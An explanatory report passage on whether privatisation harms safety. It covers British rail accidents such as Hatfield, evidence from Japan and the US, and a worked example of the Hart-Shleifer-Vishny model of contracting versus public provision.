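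According to BBC News' *Rail 'safer' after privatisation* (2007), the rail analyst Christian Wolmar argued that privatisation contributed to some crashes. His argument is strong for the Hatfield crash of October 2000, in which a cracked rail shattered under an express train and four people died. Railtrack had left maintenance to contractors and had lost much of the expertise it needed to check their work. It knew that the rail needed replacing, but the work was repeatedly delayed. The cost of emergency repairs across the network then helped to bankrupt Railtrack, and in 2002 Network Rail, a company without shareholders, took over the tracks.

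*Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways* (Evans, 2020) reports no fatal train collisions, derailments or overruns in Britain from 2008 through 2019. A fatal derailment in Scotland ended the run in August 2020. This record cannot be credited entirely to either private or public ownership, because private companies ran most of the trains while a non-profit company, later reclassified as a public body, ran the tracks.

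Studies from other countries also offer little support for the fear that private owners neglect safety. OECD figures for Japan, which broke up and privatised its national railway from 1987, show no harmful effect on train accidents. American railways were private all along, but in the 1960s they lost money, neglected their track and had more derailments. Safety improved after Congress freed them to set their own prices in 1980, probably because they could afford repairs again. Rose similarly found that more profitable airlines had fewer accidents. But the evidence on privatisation is thin. Matt Egan and colleagues searched 13,532 potentially relevant studies of its effects on health and safety in any industry and found only 11 that met their standards.

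### What a contract leaves out

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) developed the standard model of when a government should provide a service itself and when it should hire a private contractor. The choice matters when a contract can't specify every aspect of quality. If it could, the government could demand the same work from its own staff as from a contractor.

In the model, a manager can put effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into improving quality. Cutting costs saves *c(e)* but does hidden damage *b(e)*. Improving quality produces a benefit *β(i)*, after its costs. The best levels of effort are those at which one more unit of effort brings one more unit of net benefit:

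*c′(e) − b′(e) = 1* and *β′(i) = 1*

A private contractor can cut costs without asking anyone, and keeps the savings. To be paid for better quality he must bargain with the government, and the two split the gain. He therefore chooses

*c′(e) = 1* and *½β′(i) = 1*

The damage *b* has disappeared from his decision, so he cuts costs too much. He also improves quality too little.

A government employee needs permission for both kinds of change, so the damage counts again. But he too gets only half of any gain he bargains over, and his bargaining power is weaker because the government can replace him and keep part of his idea. If *λ* is the share of the gain that depends on his staying, he chooses

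*½λ[c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1* and *½λβ′(i) = 1*

He does too little of everything. Costs are therefore always lower under private ownership, while quality may be higher or lower.

An invented example shows how the balance shifts. Suppose *c(e)* is 20√*e*, *β(i)* is 20√*i* and *λ* is one half. The table shows the total gain to society after subtracting the manager's effort.

| Hidden damage for each $1 saved | Best possible | Private contractor | Government employee |
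|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | 164 | 135 | 72 |
| $0.50 | 125 | 75 | 55 |
| $0.90 | 101 | −5 | 44 |
| $2.00 | 100 | −225 | 44 |

With these numbers, the contractor is better as long as it causes less than about 63 cents of damage for each dollar it saves. Hart and colleagues assume that the damage never exceeds the saving, but with hazardous technology it easily can. The firm in this report's first example caused $10 of expected damage for each dollar it saved by rejecting a safety measure. If nobody could write such a measure into a contract or a regulation, public ownership would be much better under the model.

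The model also predicts that private supply can be ideal when customers can judge quality and switch suppliers, because a firm that cuts corners then loses revenue. Airlines come closer to meeting these conditions than reactor owners do, but even airline passengers need regulators to judge safety. Hart and colleagues add that a regulation can be treated as an incomplete contract, because the firm still decides whatever the rules don't cover.

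The evidence fits the model only partly. The model is about quality that nobody can write down, so the finding that public water utilities broke more written rules than private ones does not contradict it. The divestiture studies of American reactors have the same limitation, because they could measure only what the regulator recorded. British railways fit the model better. Officially counted accidents became rarer, while the rail at Hatfield deteriorated under contracts that gave Railtrack poor control over the work. Network Rail later brought track maintenance back in-house. Under the model, that is the better arrangement when hidden cost-cutting is dangerous.

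Economists also disagree about why public managers have weak incentives. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* attributes this to softer budgets rather than to how easily the managers can be replaced. A public manager who overspends can expect more money. This can be good for safety, as it probably was in Rickover's programme, but it also gives the manager less reason to look for improvements.

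The model's weakest assumption for hazardous technology is that the government cares about all the harm. A public manager cuts fewer corners in the model only because he needs permission from an official who represents the public. At Mayak the officials wanted plutonium, so needing their permission didn't protect the public. Hart and colleagues do consider corrupt politicians, who privatise too much because they can collect larger bribes by selling a public asset cheaply, and politicians who privatise too little because they want to reward public-sector unions. But they don't consider a government that values output more than its citizens' safety and can hide the consequences.
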